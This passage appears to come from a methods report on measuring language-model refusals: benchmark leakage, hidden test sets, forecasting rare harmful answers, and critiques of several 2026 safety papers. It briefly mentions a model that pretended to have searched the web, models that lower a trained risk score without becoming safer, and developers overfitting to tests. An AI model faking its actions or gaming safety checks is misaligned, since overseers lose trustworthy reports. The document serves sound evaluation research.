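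Beyer and colleagues propose that dataset creators define fixed training and test splits in advance, so that every team holds out the same prompts. Many papers currently select their own 40 to 159 prompts and document the choice poorly, so readers can't tell whether one paper's test prompts were in another paper's training data. The proposal works only if the creators separate near-duplicates before splitting the dataset.

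They also want data set maintainers to release new test prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. Prompts written after a model's training ended cannot have leaked into its training data. One batch can be harder than the next, so scores from different quarters may not be comparable. A developer should therefore run the original and fine-tuned models on the same batch.

### Choosing the version with the best test score

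A test set can also influence a model when it is used to choose which version to publish. In the SafeLoRA comparison by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the "safest" version of Llama-3.1-8B was the one that gave the fewest harmful answers to the test prompts, and its rate on those same prompts, 2.5%, was the reported result. The most accurate version gave harmful answers to 3.2% of them, a difference of about 13 prompts out of 1,840.

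The lowest of several scores usually understates that version's true compliance rate, because a version can score lowest by being safer or by being lucky. If a team trains several versions that all have a true compliance rate of 5%, and their scores on 400 prompts vary independently, the lowest score, which the team publishes, will usually be below 5%.

| Versions tested | Average of the lowest score |
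|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.5% |

With 20 versions, the published model appears to comply almost 40% less often than it really does. The bias is smaller in practice when all the versions answer the same prompts, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. It also shrinks as prompts are added. If the versions differ in safety, the published one will often be among the safer ones, but its score will still tend to overstate its safety.

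The 2.5% for the safest SafeLoRA version is therefore a less reliable estimate than the 3.2% for the most accurate one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the most accurate version by its results on mathematics problems, so luck on the safety prompts had little effect on the choice.

*Safety for Whom?* mostly avoids the problem by comparing methods after the same number of epochs instead of picking the best epoch for each. It also suggests that developers decide when to stop training based on the measured balance between safety and over-refusal. Developers who do this need one set of prompts for choosing the stopping point and another for reporting the result.

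Beyer and colleagues propose a small development set, mainly to save computing time, but it could also let a team compare dozens of versions of a model without using the main test. For this to work, the main set must exclude the development prompts and their near-duplicates. The team must also not train the model further in response to a disappointing final result, because that would turn the main test into a development set.

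### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

A public test set cannot prevent anyone from training on it. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that runs AI benchmarks, therefore keeps half of its safety test secret. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which has 24,000 English prompts. Developers can use 12,000 for practice, and MLCommons grades systems on the other 12,000. Each half has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories:

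- five kinds of physical harm: violence, sex crimes, the sexual abuse of children, self-harm, and weapons that can kill many people at once;
- five kinds of other harm: hate, defamation, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy, and breaches of intellectual property;
- two kinds that depend on the context: sexual content, and expert advice on subjects such as health or law.

In some prompts the user asks bluntly for something harmful. In others the user knows a little about safety training and gives a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The prompts do not represent an expert attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

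MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists English and French for version 1.1, with the same numbers of practice and official prompts in each language. MLCommons has since added a draft jailbreak benchmark. The MLCommons website describes all the practice prompts as public, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, only a tenth are openly available and developers have to request the rest.

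Keeping half the prompts secret protects against a developer training on the exact test prompts. It protects less against training on the practice prompts, because MLCommons drew both halves at random from one pool. The three suppliers who wrote the pool could write several variants of one original prompt, as long as they were not essentially the same, so the two halves probably contain variants of some of the same prompts. The official test is therefore on rung 1 for a developer who trained on the practice set, and higher for one who did not.

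MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and serious violations can lead to a permanent ban. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to look for signs of overfitting. It keeps the details of its judge secret because a developer could otherwise use a copy of the judge to filter answers and get a perfect score.

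Another rule requires a company that advertises a result to use the same weights, system prompt and safety features as in the test. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a grade for the original model does not apply to the fine-tuned one.

A grade of "Excellent" requires violations in no more than 0.1% of answers, which is 12 of the 12,000 official prompts. MLCommons also grades each category separately, with a limit of one violation in 1,000 answers for "Excellent". Even a system with no violations in a category could have a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the category grade doesn't show that the rate is below 0.1%. The lower grades depend on how a system compares with two of the best small open models. Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the judge the largest source of uncertainty, and some systems' error bands span more than one grade. The grades don't cover over-refusal, so a developer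 has to measure it with another test.

### Internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

Large AI companies also run private refusal tests and summarise the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. OpenAI uses a standard set of disallowed requests and tests of over-refusal. It has added a harder "challenge" set to measure further progress, which suggests that the standard set no longer left much room for improvement. The main measure is the share of answers that are not unsafe, so a model can pass without refusing.

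OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from real use and from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. It reports that Astra responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. Real requests have an advantage over invented ones, but a company can rarely publish them without risking its users' privacy. If the company collects prompts because an older model failed on them, the set is also biased against that model, and a new model can look better without being safer overall.

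Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to a high share of single-turn harmful requests, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and performed about as well overall on these safeguards as Opus 4.8. Similar high scores for successive models may mean that the models are equally safe or that the test is saturated. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests of longer conversations to keep up with new kinds of misuse. Such updates keep a test relevant but make scores harder to compare over time.

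In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes one test as apparently saturated. That test measures how well a version of the model without safety training can run an influence campaign, so it concerns capability, not refusals. Readers would also want to know whether a refusal test is saturated, and ideally the number of prompts that any recent model still fails.

### What secrecy hides, and how outsiders can check

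Keeping a test set hidden makes leakage less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the prompts. Golchin and Wetter could count the near-duplicates among AdvBench's 520 prompts only because anyone can download the file. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a hidden set omits a kind of harm, relies on blunt wording or includes requests that a model ought to answer.

A tester who sends hidden prompts to a company's commercial service gives that company a copy of them. Many of the people who built AILuminate work for companies with an interest in the results, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, so the test's credibility depends on MLCommons keeping the official prompts away from those companies' model developers. A team that submits many versions to a hidden test and publishes the best grade also gains from luck, as it would with a public test.

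Publishing the number of prompts in each category solves part of the problem. AILuminate's counts show that one twelfth of the prompts concern self-harm and that none test long conversations, but they do not show whether 1,000 prompts on self-harm make 1,000 different requests or 100.

Readers can learn more from a published sample of the prompts, provided it was chosen at random. AILuminate's practice set is useful because it comes from the same pool as the official set. If a reviewer found that 30 of 300 randomly chosen practice prompts were ambiguous, the share in the official set would probably be between about 7% and 14%. Readers can't make such an estimate from examples a company has hand-picked.

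Repetition is hard to detect even in a random sample. Suppose every prompt in a set of 12,000 has one near-duplicate. In a random tenth of the set, only about 10% of the sampled prompts would appear alongside their near-duplicate, so the set would look far more varied than it is. Someone has to check the whole set for near-duplicates and publish the number of distinct groups.

An outside auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could also compare the test prompts with the developer's training data and report the overlap without revealing any prompts. Neither a category count nor a sample allows that comparison. The audit's value depends on what the auditor can access and is free to publish. MLCommons does something more limited. It publishes a list of ways its benchmark could fail and the remedies it has and has not adopted. One remedy that Ghosh and colleagues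 mark as not adopted is a prominent statement that the benchmark covers only a small part of the possible inputs.

Companies can also disclose when they built a test. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. Those evaluations cover more than refusals, but the same information would be useful for a refusal test and would reveal nothing about the prompts.

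Secrecy can also be temporary. A benchmark's owner could keep each quarterly set private while it is in use and publish it when the next one replaces it. Outsiders could then check what the prompts behind past results covered, though only after people had relied on those results. A developer with a single fine-tuned model can do this on a small scale by writing new prompts after choosing the final version, running the original and fine-tuned models on them once, and publishing the prompts with the results.

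## Predicting rare failures in deployment from a small test set

Fresh prompts protect a result against leakage, but a test can still be too small to contain the failures that matter. Suppose a model gives harmful help once in every 100,000 requests, and a developer tests it on 1,000 prompts drawn in the same proportions as users' requests. The chance that the test contains no failure is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.99

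If a model fails on one in 100,000 user requests, a developer who tests it on 1,000 randomly sampled requests would see a perfect score 99% of the time. In a million requests, the model would fail about ten times on average, and the chance of at least one failure would be above 99.99%. A test would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

Whether a small test set is enough depends on the claim. An average-case claim is about the share of requests a model helps with, such as "the model complies with fewer than 1% of requests like these". A perfect score on 1,000 prompts supports that claim because it puts the compliance rate at no more than about 0.3%, and the claim stays true however many people use the model. A worst-case claim is about the most harmful answer anyone will get, such as "nobody will get weapon instructions from this model". The same score is very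 weak evidence for this claim, since a rate of 0.3% would allow 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests.

### How close a refusal came to failing

One answer to a prompt shows only whether the model refused that time. A model may refuse two prompts in a test even though its chance of helping is 1 in 50 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular behaviour.

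A model that refuses a harmful request once often still has a small chance of giving a harmful answer if asked again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

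Judge errors could account for part of these increases. A judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63% of requests at least once if each request were sampled 10,000 times, even if the model never failed.

Elicitation probabilities could still reveal a difference between the original and fine-tuned models on a saturated benchmark. If the highest probabilities rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, that would show that fine-tuning had weakened the refusals.

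Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three measures of risk for a deployment with n requests:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n requests.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each request once.

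If the requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table compares two invented models, each of which receives 100,000 requests.

| Model | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency, 50% threshold | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer | 0.001% | 0 | 63% |
| One request has a 63% chance and the rest have none | 63% | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |

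The aggregate risk is the same, but anyone who finds the second model's dangerous request can repeat it and share it with others, while the first model has no request worth sharing.

### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives some reason to expect the logarithm of S to follow a straight line among the highest scores:

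ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to find Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so:

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(Their paper prints the last formula with the sign of b reversed.) Converting Q(n) back into a probability gives the forecast of the worst-query risk among n requests:

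p = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

Suppose a line fitted to the results of a 1,000-prompt test shows one prompt in 100 with an elicitation probability p above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 with p above 1 in 10,000. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line stays straight, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of requests increases tenfold.

| Requests | Forecast worst-query risk |
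|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The developer would probably have seen 1,000 refusals in the test, but the forecast implies that the worst of a million requests would get a harmful answer about one time in 15.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The team split these into test and deployment sets, and used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. In this experiment, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers.

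The baseline assumed that the scores of all the prompts followed a bell curve. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Result | Ten highest scores | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, all forecasts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Mean error, 100 test prompts | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean error, 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

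An error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that figure and the mean of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of more than 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large factor could mean a small absolute error. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is a more serious problem because low forecasts would make a developer overconfident.

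The paper's introduction reports a higher success rate, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. That figure covers only forecasts for 90,000 prompts from tests of 900, while the 72% figure also covers much smaller tests. The 86% figure is a fair guide for a developer who has about 900 prompts and wants a forecast for about 100 times as many. Neither figure covers forecasts for billions of requests, because the experiments never extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude.

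The method did better on behaviour frequency, with a mean error of 0.8 against 3.7 for the baseline. When forecasting aggregate risk for up to 500,000 requests from 1,000 test prompts, its mean error was 1.3, against 2.5 for the baseline.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to an ordinary refusal test, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had a mean error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no prompt would exceed the highest probability in the test. But with 100 answers per prompt, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 1%, which leaves much less room for large errors. Sampling 100 answers for each of 1,000 prompts also means generating and grading 100,000 answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026)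 suggests that more precise estimates for individual prompts could improve these forecasts.

### When the test lacks the worst kind of request

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so each kind of request is as likely to appear in one as in the other. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both sets from the same generated prompts, which is the lowest rung of the ladder of independence. They did not study changes in what users ask, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

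Extrapolation cannot account for kinds of request that are missing from the test. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses an unusual format in which the model nearly always gives harmful help. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, so the line will almost certainly be fitted only to other kinds of request. In the invented example above, the forecast for a million requests would still be 6.5%, although the chance of harmful help would be close to 100% for about 20 of them.

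Near-duplicate prompts cause a related problem. In a set like AdvBench, the ten highest scores could come from ten versions of the same request, and the line would then show how the score varies with that request's wording.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. The prompts came from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The behaviour being forecast was starting an answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

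Their analysis helps explain why errors can go in either direction. Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. A rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low. A curved tail can make it too high or too low. In an artificial task, Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the other families, and the squared error more than quadrupled.

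Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its highest risks follow a straight line. In the artificial task, where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords. But because the risk score is then part of the training, a model could lower it without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its answer. They therefore also sampled full answers. One model with 4 billion parameters leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers before this fine-tuning and in none after it.

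Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for "unseen queries", but their test is easy. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, then randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to the test set and the rest to deployment. Nearly every deployment prompt therefore had a paraphrase in the test set. The rewordings are more useful as evidence of how much phrasing affects a model's answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

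### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to users' conversations can test a new model on those instead of inventing prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations. They removed the old model's last answer from each conversation, had the new model reply instead, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the new model's rate after release.

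For types of harmful content whose real rate later changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts, which it had collected because earlier models failed on them, predicted it correctly 54% of the time. Such prompts can expose weaknesses, but they were hardly better than chance at predicting whether failures would increase or decrease.

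For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute that error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service. Using WildChat instead of recent private conversations increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to be useful to outsiders.

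Replaying old conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which ordinary requests preserve the real proportions but give poor estimates of the rarest events. Old conversations may also contain nothing that tests a new capability.

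### Weighting compliance by how often people ask

Most developers have only benchmark scores, and a benchmark's mix of harms rarely matches what users ask. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose weighting each category's compliance rate by its prevalence, the share of real requests that fall into it:

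calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper illustrates the formula with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat. Two of the four printed results do not match the formula. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but the paper prints 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.009, but the paper prints 0.0012.

The paper's main table seems to swap the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence, but not their prevalences. The appendix gives refusal rates of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, the reverse of the main table, and its results fit the formula. All figures in the table below are per million user messages.

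| Category | Refusal rate, main table | Messages in category | Harmful answers, as printed | Recomputed from main table | Using appendix refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 1,400 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Violence | 80.6% | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,530 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,010 | 11,500 |

The printed figure of 11,500 harmful answers about violence cannot be right, because that category has only 7,900 messages. At the rates in the appendix, sexual content produces nearly ten times as many harmful answers as violence, although the refusal rates differ by only about 4 points. The correction reverses the printed order of the two categories but supports the general argument that similar refusal rates can lead to very different numbers of harmful answers.

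The prevalences are much less certain than the refusal rates. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free, anonymous access to ChatGPT, which they acknowledge may have attracted people with more toxic requests. An OpenAI moderation tool flagged 5.93% of WildChat messages as sexual, compared with 0.08% in ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. Using ShareGPT instead would cut the estimate for sexual content by a factor of about 74. It would also cut the estimate for self-harm to roughly zero, whatever the model's refusal rate, because the share of ShareGPT messages flagged for self-harm rounds to 0.00%.

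A few persistent users can also affect prevalence. One jailbreak prompt for erotic writing appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users. Services also have different audiences. In *ShareChat* (2025), average toxicity scores ranged from 0.0088 for conversations with Perplexity to 0.0407 for those with Claude.

The formula also combines rates for two different sets of requests. The moderation tool flags messages with violent or sexual content, which could include a scene from a crime novel, while AIR 2024 contains requests that a model is supposed to refuse. Multiplying the two rates assumes the model treats both sets alike.

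### Why frequency is not risk

A calibrated frequency is still an average-case measure. It counts a crude insult and a working weapon design as one harmful answer each, so common, mild harms tend to dominate the total. Yu and colleagues make this point themselves, and extend the formula to include severity:

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

Suppose that 1% of requests ask for insults and the model complies with 20% of them, while 1 in 10 million asks for help with a weapon and the model complies with 10% of those. The model then writes insults 200,000 times as often as it helps with a weapon. Weapons contribute more to the expected harm only if helping with one is more than 200,000 times as bad as writing an insult. That may well be true of a weapon that could kill many people, but neither the benchmark nor the record of conversations can show whether it is.

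An average cost can obscure the worst outcomes, even when harm is measured in money. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of copyright claims against a service with about 1,000 daily users. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% share of jailbreak requests, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.65 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000. At these rates, the service would face only 0.44 legal claims a year, so about two years in three would cost nothing.

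The $31,591 figure is the centre of past awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost has to be calculated from their ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the average is about $400,000 and the expected yearly cost is closer to $180,000. Most of that increase comes from rare, very large awards.

Exposure estimates can also reflect a product's popularity more than its safety. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that a GPT model and a Claude model both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated that the burden of potential harm was 14 times greater for the GPT model, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health agency can use that estimate to decide where to act first, but not to judge which model handles these conversations better.

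If the users and their requests stay the same, a developer can compare a fine-tuned model with its original within a single category without knowing how common those requests are. If compliance with requests about self-harm rises from 1% to 3%, the number of harmful answers triples however common the requests are. Prevalence matters only when the developer adds categories together, and the total can then hide a grave loss in one of them. Suppose fine-tuning lowers compliance with sexual requests from 20% to 15% and raises compliance with weapon requests from 0% to 5%. If sexual requests are as common as in WildChat and one message in a million is a weapon request, the fine-tuned model would give nearly 3,000 fewer harmful answers per million messages. Over a billion messages, it would also give about 50 harmful answers about weapons where the original would have refused, so each category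 still needs its own margin.

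## How reviewers judge a prompt set

Many papers that make a safety claim are mainly about something else, such as a new training method, and give the refusal test a page or less. A reviewer has to decide whether the test's prompts support the safety claim. Three papers from 2026 tested refusals in very different ways, and each supports some of its conclusions better than others.

### Five training runs and 770 prompts

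Heimann and Jacob (2026) proposed giving more weight to the part of a training example that the model most needs to learn (*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*). In a worked solution to a school mathematics problem, the final answer is about 5% of the text, so it has about 5% of the influence on ordinary fine-tuning. Their method can raise that share to half. They expected it to protect behaviour that the training data don't cover, including refusals.

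They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, on 2,000 problems from GSM8K. The refusal test had 420 harmful prompts (200 from XSTest, 120 from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench) and 350 harmless ones (250 from XSTest and 100 from JailbreakBench). They trained each version five times, with a new sample of problems each time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. J is again the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, and the d′ column is calculated from the same two rates.

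| Version | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | J | d′ | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.5% | 19.8% | 0.757 | 2.54 | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 7.3% | 0.737 | 2.33 | 68.4% |
| Half the weight on the answer | 85.7% | 10.2% | 0.755 | 2.34 | 67.4% |
| More than half | 89.2% | 11.3% | 0.779 | 2.45 | 64.8% |

The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals is strong, because the refusal rate fell by 14.5 points and the standard deviation across the five runs was only 1.7 points. There is weaker evidence that the new method helps. Giving the answer half the weight preserved 4.8 points of refusals on average, with a gain in all five runs (p = 0.036), but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.1 points. The method might therefore prevent anywhere from almost none of the loss to nearly two thirds of it.

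Heimann and Jacob also report a much more impressive statistic, a trend across four weightings with a z-score of 7.48. Treating all 8,400 answers as independent gives about 7.8, but they aren't independent, because they came from 20 fine-tuned models answering the same 420 prompts. For a claim about a training method, the p-value based on five runs is the better guide.

A rise in J, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, does not by itself show that a method improved the model's ability to tell the two apart. Researchers who conclude that it does are assuming that a general change in the model's reluctance to answer would leave J the same, which is usually wrong. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that seems more dangerous than some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both refusal rates, but rarely by the same number of points, so J usually changes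 even though the model is no better at judging prompts.

Signal detection theory, which deals with yes-or-no judgements of this kind, separates the two effects with the measure d′:

d′ = z(h) − z(b)

Here h and b are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. If the apparent danger of each kind of prompt follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both, d′ stays constant when the threshold moves. For ordinary fine-tuning it is:

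z(0.810) − z(0.073) = 0.88 + 1.45 = 2.33

With half the weight on the answer, d′ is 2.34, which is nearly identical. By this measure, that version refuses more readily but is no better at distinguishing what to refuse. Neither measure is conclusive, because the bell-curve assumption behind d′ may not hold and the paper presents J only as a descriptive figure. A reviewer could ask for both measures for each of the five runs.

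A reviewer could also ask for separate results on the three prompt sets, the rule for choosing the 120 AdvBench prompts, and a hand check of some of the judge's grades. The test's strengths are that it includes the original model, measures over-refusal, and repeats the training. None of the mathematics problems resemble the test prompts, so leakage from the fine-tuning data is unlikely.

The results also depend on the model and the data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca. Heimann and Jacob expect their method not to help with data like Alpaca, where the part to be learned makes up most of the response. Most of their paper is about teaching models legal and medical facts, but they tested the method's effect on refusals only with mathematics. The results support the claim that the method preserved some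 refusals in one small model trained on mathematics, but a developer of a legal assistant would need a new test.

### Prompts chosen because two models disagree

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) investigated which of a model's weights produce its refusals. They copied some weights from a safety-trained model into a matching base model without that training, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They did this with two pairs of models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

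For each test, they kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. This filter suits their question, because a prompt that both models refuse cannot show which weights made the difference. But it also sets the safety-trained model's starting refusal rate at 100% and the base model's at 0%, whatever their ordinary refusal rates are.

Suppose a base model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and the safety-trained model refuses those 60 and another 35. The filter keeps only those 35 prompts. A hybrid that refuses 61% of them might refuse about 81 of the original 100, or fewer if copying the weights stopped it from refusing some prompts that the base model refused. The test cannot detect that damage because it leaves out every prompt the base model refused.

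The main finding is still convincing, because the effect is large enough to show with 30 prompts. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has attention layers, which combine information from different words, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. In the first pair of models, copying the MLP weights produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 prompts, while copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. On a new set of 100 filtered prompts, the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and the attention weights 8.

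Some other conclusions depend on much smaller differences. Zong and colleagues searched for the most useful block of four MLP layers, and the search selected layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. But on the 100 prompts, that block produced 13 refusals and the next best produced 11. In two of the six searches, a tie-breaking rule decided the result, because five blocks tied at three refusals in one and all eight tied at zero in the other. The agreement between searches is some evidence, but three benchmarks on the same pair of models are not three independent tests. If each pair counted only once, the two results would match by chance about one time in eight.

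The team also reports that adding more safety-trained weights can reduce refusals. The largest drop was from 24 to 19 of 30 prompts. Even if no prompt changed in the other direction, an exact McNemar test would give:

2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06

On the larger set, refusals fell from 64 to 61, a drop for which the lowest possible p-value is 0.25. The search had also picked the smaller combinations of blocks because they did well on these same prompts, so their results on these prompts overstate how well they work.

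The models answered at a temperature of 0.6, so chance affected which prompts passed the filter. A base model that refuses a prompt half the time could answer it during filtering and refuse it later. Five transplants each produced eight refusals on the 100 prompts, but the base model might refuse at least as many on a second attempt. Running it again would show whether it does.

Over-refusal is the least certain result. On one benchmark, one hybrid was tested with only five harmless prompts. It refused none, which is compatible with an over-refusal rate of up to 45%.

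Zong and colleagues read every answer themselves, which removes the risk of an unreliable automated judge. They acknowledge that their larger test does not show how the results would generalise to unfiltered prompts. The paper is good evidence that MLP weights account for most of the transferred refusals in these models. None of its percentages is an ordinary refusal rate, so a developer should not quote them in a safety claim.

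### A refusal rate and a harm score that conflict

*RefusalGuard* presents a fine-tuning method that discourages changes to the parts of a model's internal activity associated with refusing. In the main experiment, the team trained several models on ten harmful examples, then tested them on three sets of harmful requests, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and DirectHarm4. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on these sets was 69% to 75% after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA and 2% or less with the new method.

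A reviewer who looked only at those rates would probably accept that the model still refused after fine-tuning. The same table gives the share of answers that received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness score.

| Model and benchmark, with the new method | Attack success | Refused | Highest harm scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0.9% | 99.2% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DirectHarm4 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 33.0% |
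| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 1.3% | 98.7% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, DirectHarm4 | 2.9% | 97.1% | 35.5% |

These figures are hard to reconcile. If Llama refused 99.2% of the AdvBench requests and 21% of its answers were among the most harmful, at least 20% of the answers must have been counted as both refusals and among the most harmful. Some answers may have opened with a refusal and then helped, or one of the two measures may be wrong. If the harm scores are right, the model gave seriously harmful answers to about a fifth of the requests. A reviewer should ask to see the answers that were counted both ways.

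The new method does better than ordinary LoRA on both measures. On AdvBench, 67% of the answers from the LoRA version of Llama received the highest harm scores, compared with 21% for the new method. These results support a claim that the method greatly reduces the damage, but not the team's suggestion that the refusal mechanism "remains intact".

The paper also describes the attack success rates as comparable to those of the original models, but its main results include no original model. A separate analysis tracks Llama during training, where the rate rose from 7% at the start to 12% with the new method and to 41% with a version that lacked its protection. The increase to 12% might be acceptable, but the paper doesn't define how large an acceptable increase would be.

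The number of prompts is unclear too. For Gemma-2-2B, the paper reports an attack success rate of 0.0189 on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. No whole number of failures out of 520 gives that rate, but 3 out of 159 does, and the refusal rates and harm scores in the same rows also fit 159 prompts. The corresponding DirectHarm4 figures fit 313 prompts, the size of a different benchmark, StrongREJECT. For Llama, the rate of 1.8% on JailbreakBench would mean 1.8 failures in 100 requests. Averaging several runs could produce that rate, but the paper does not describe repeated runs.

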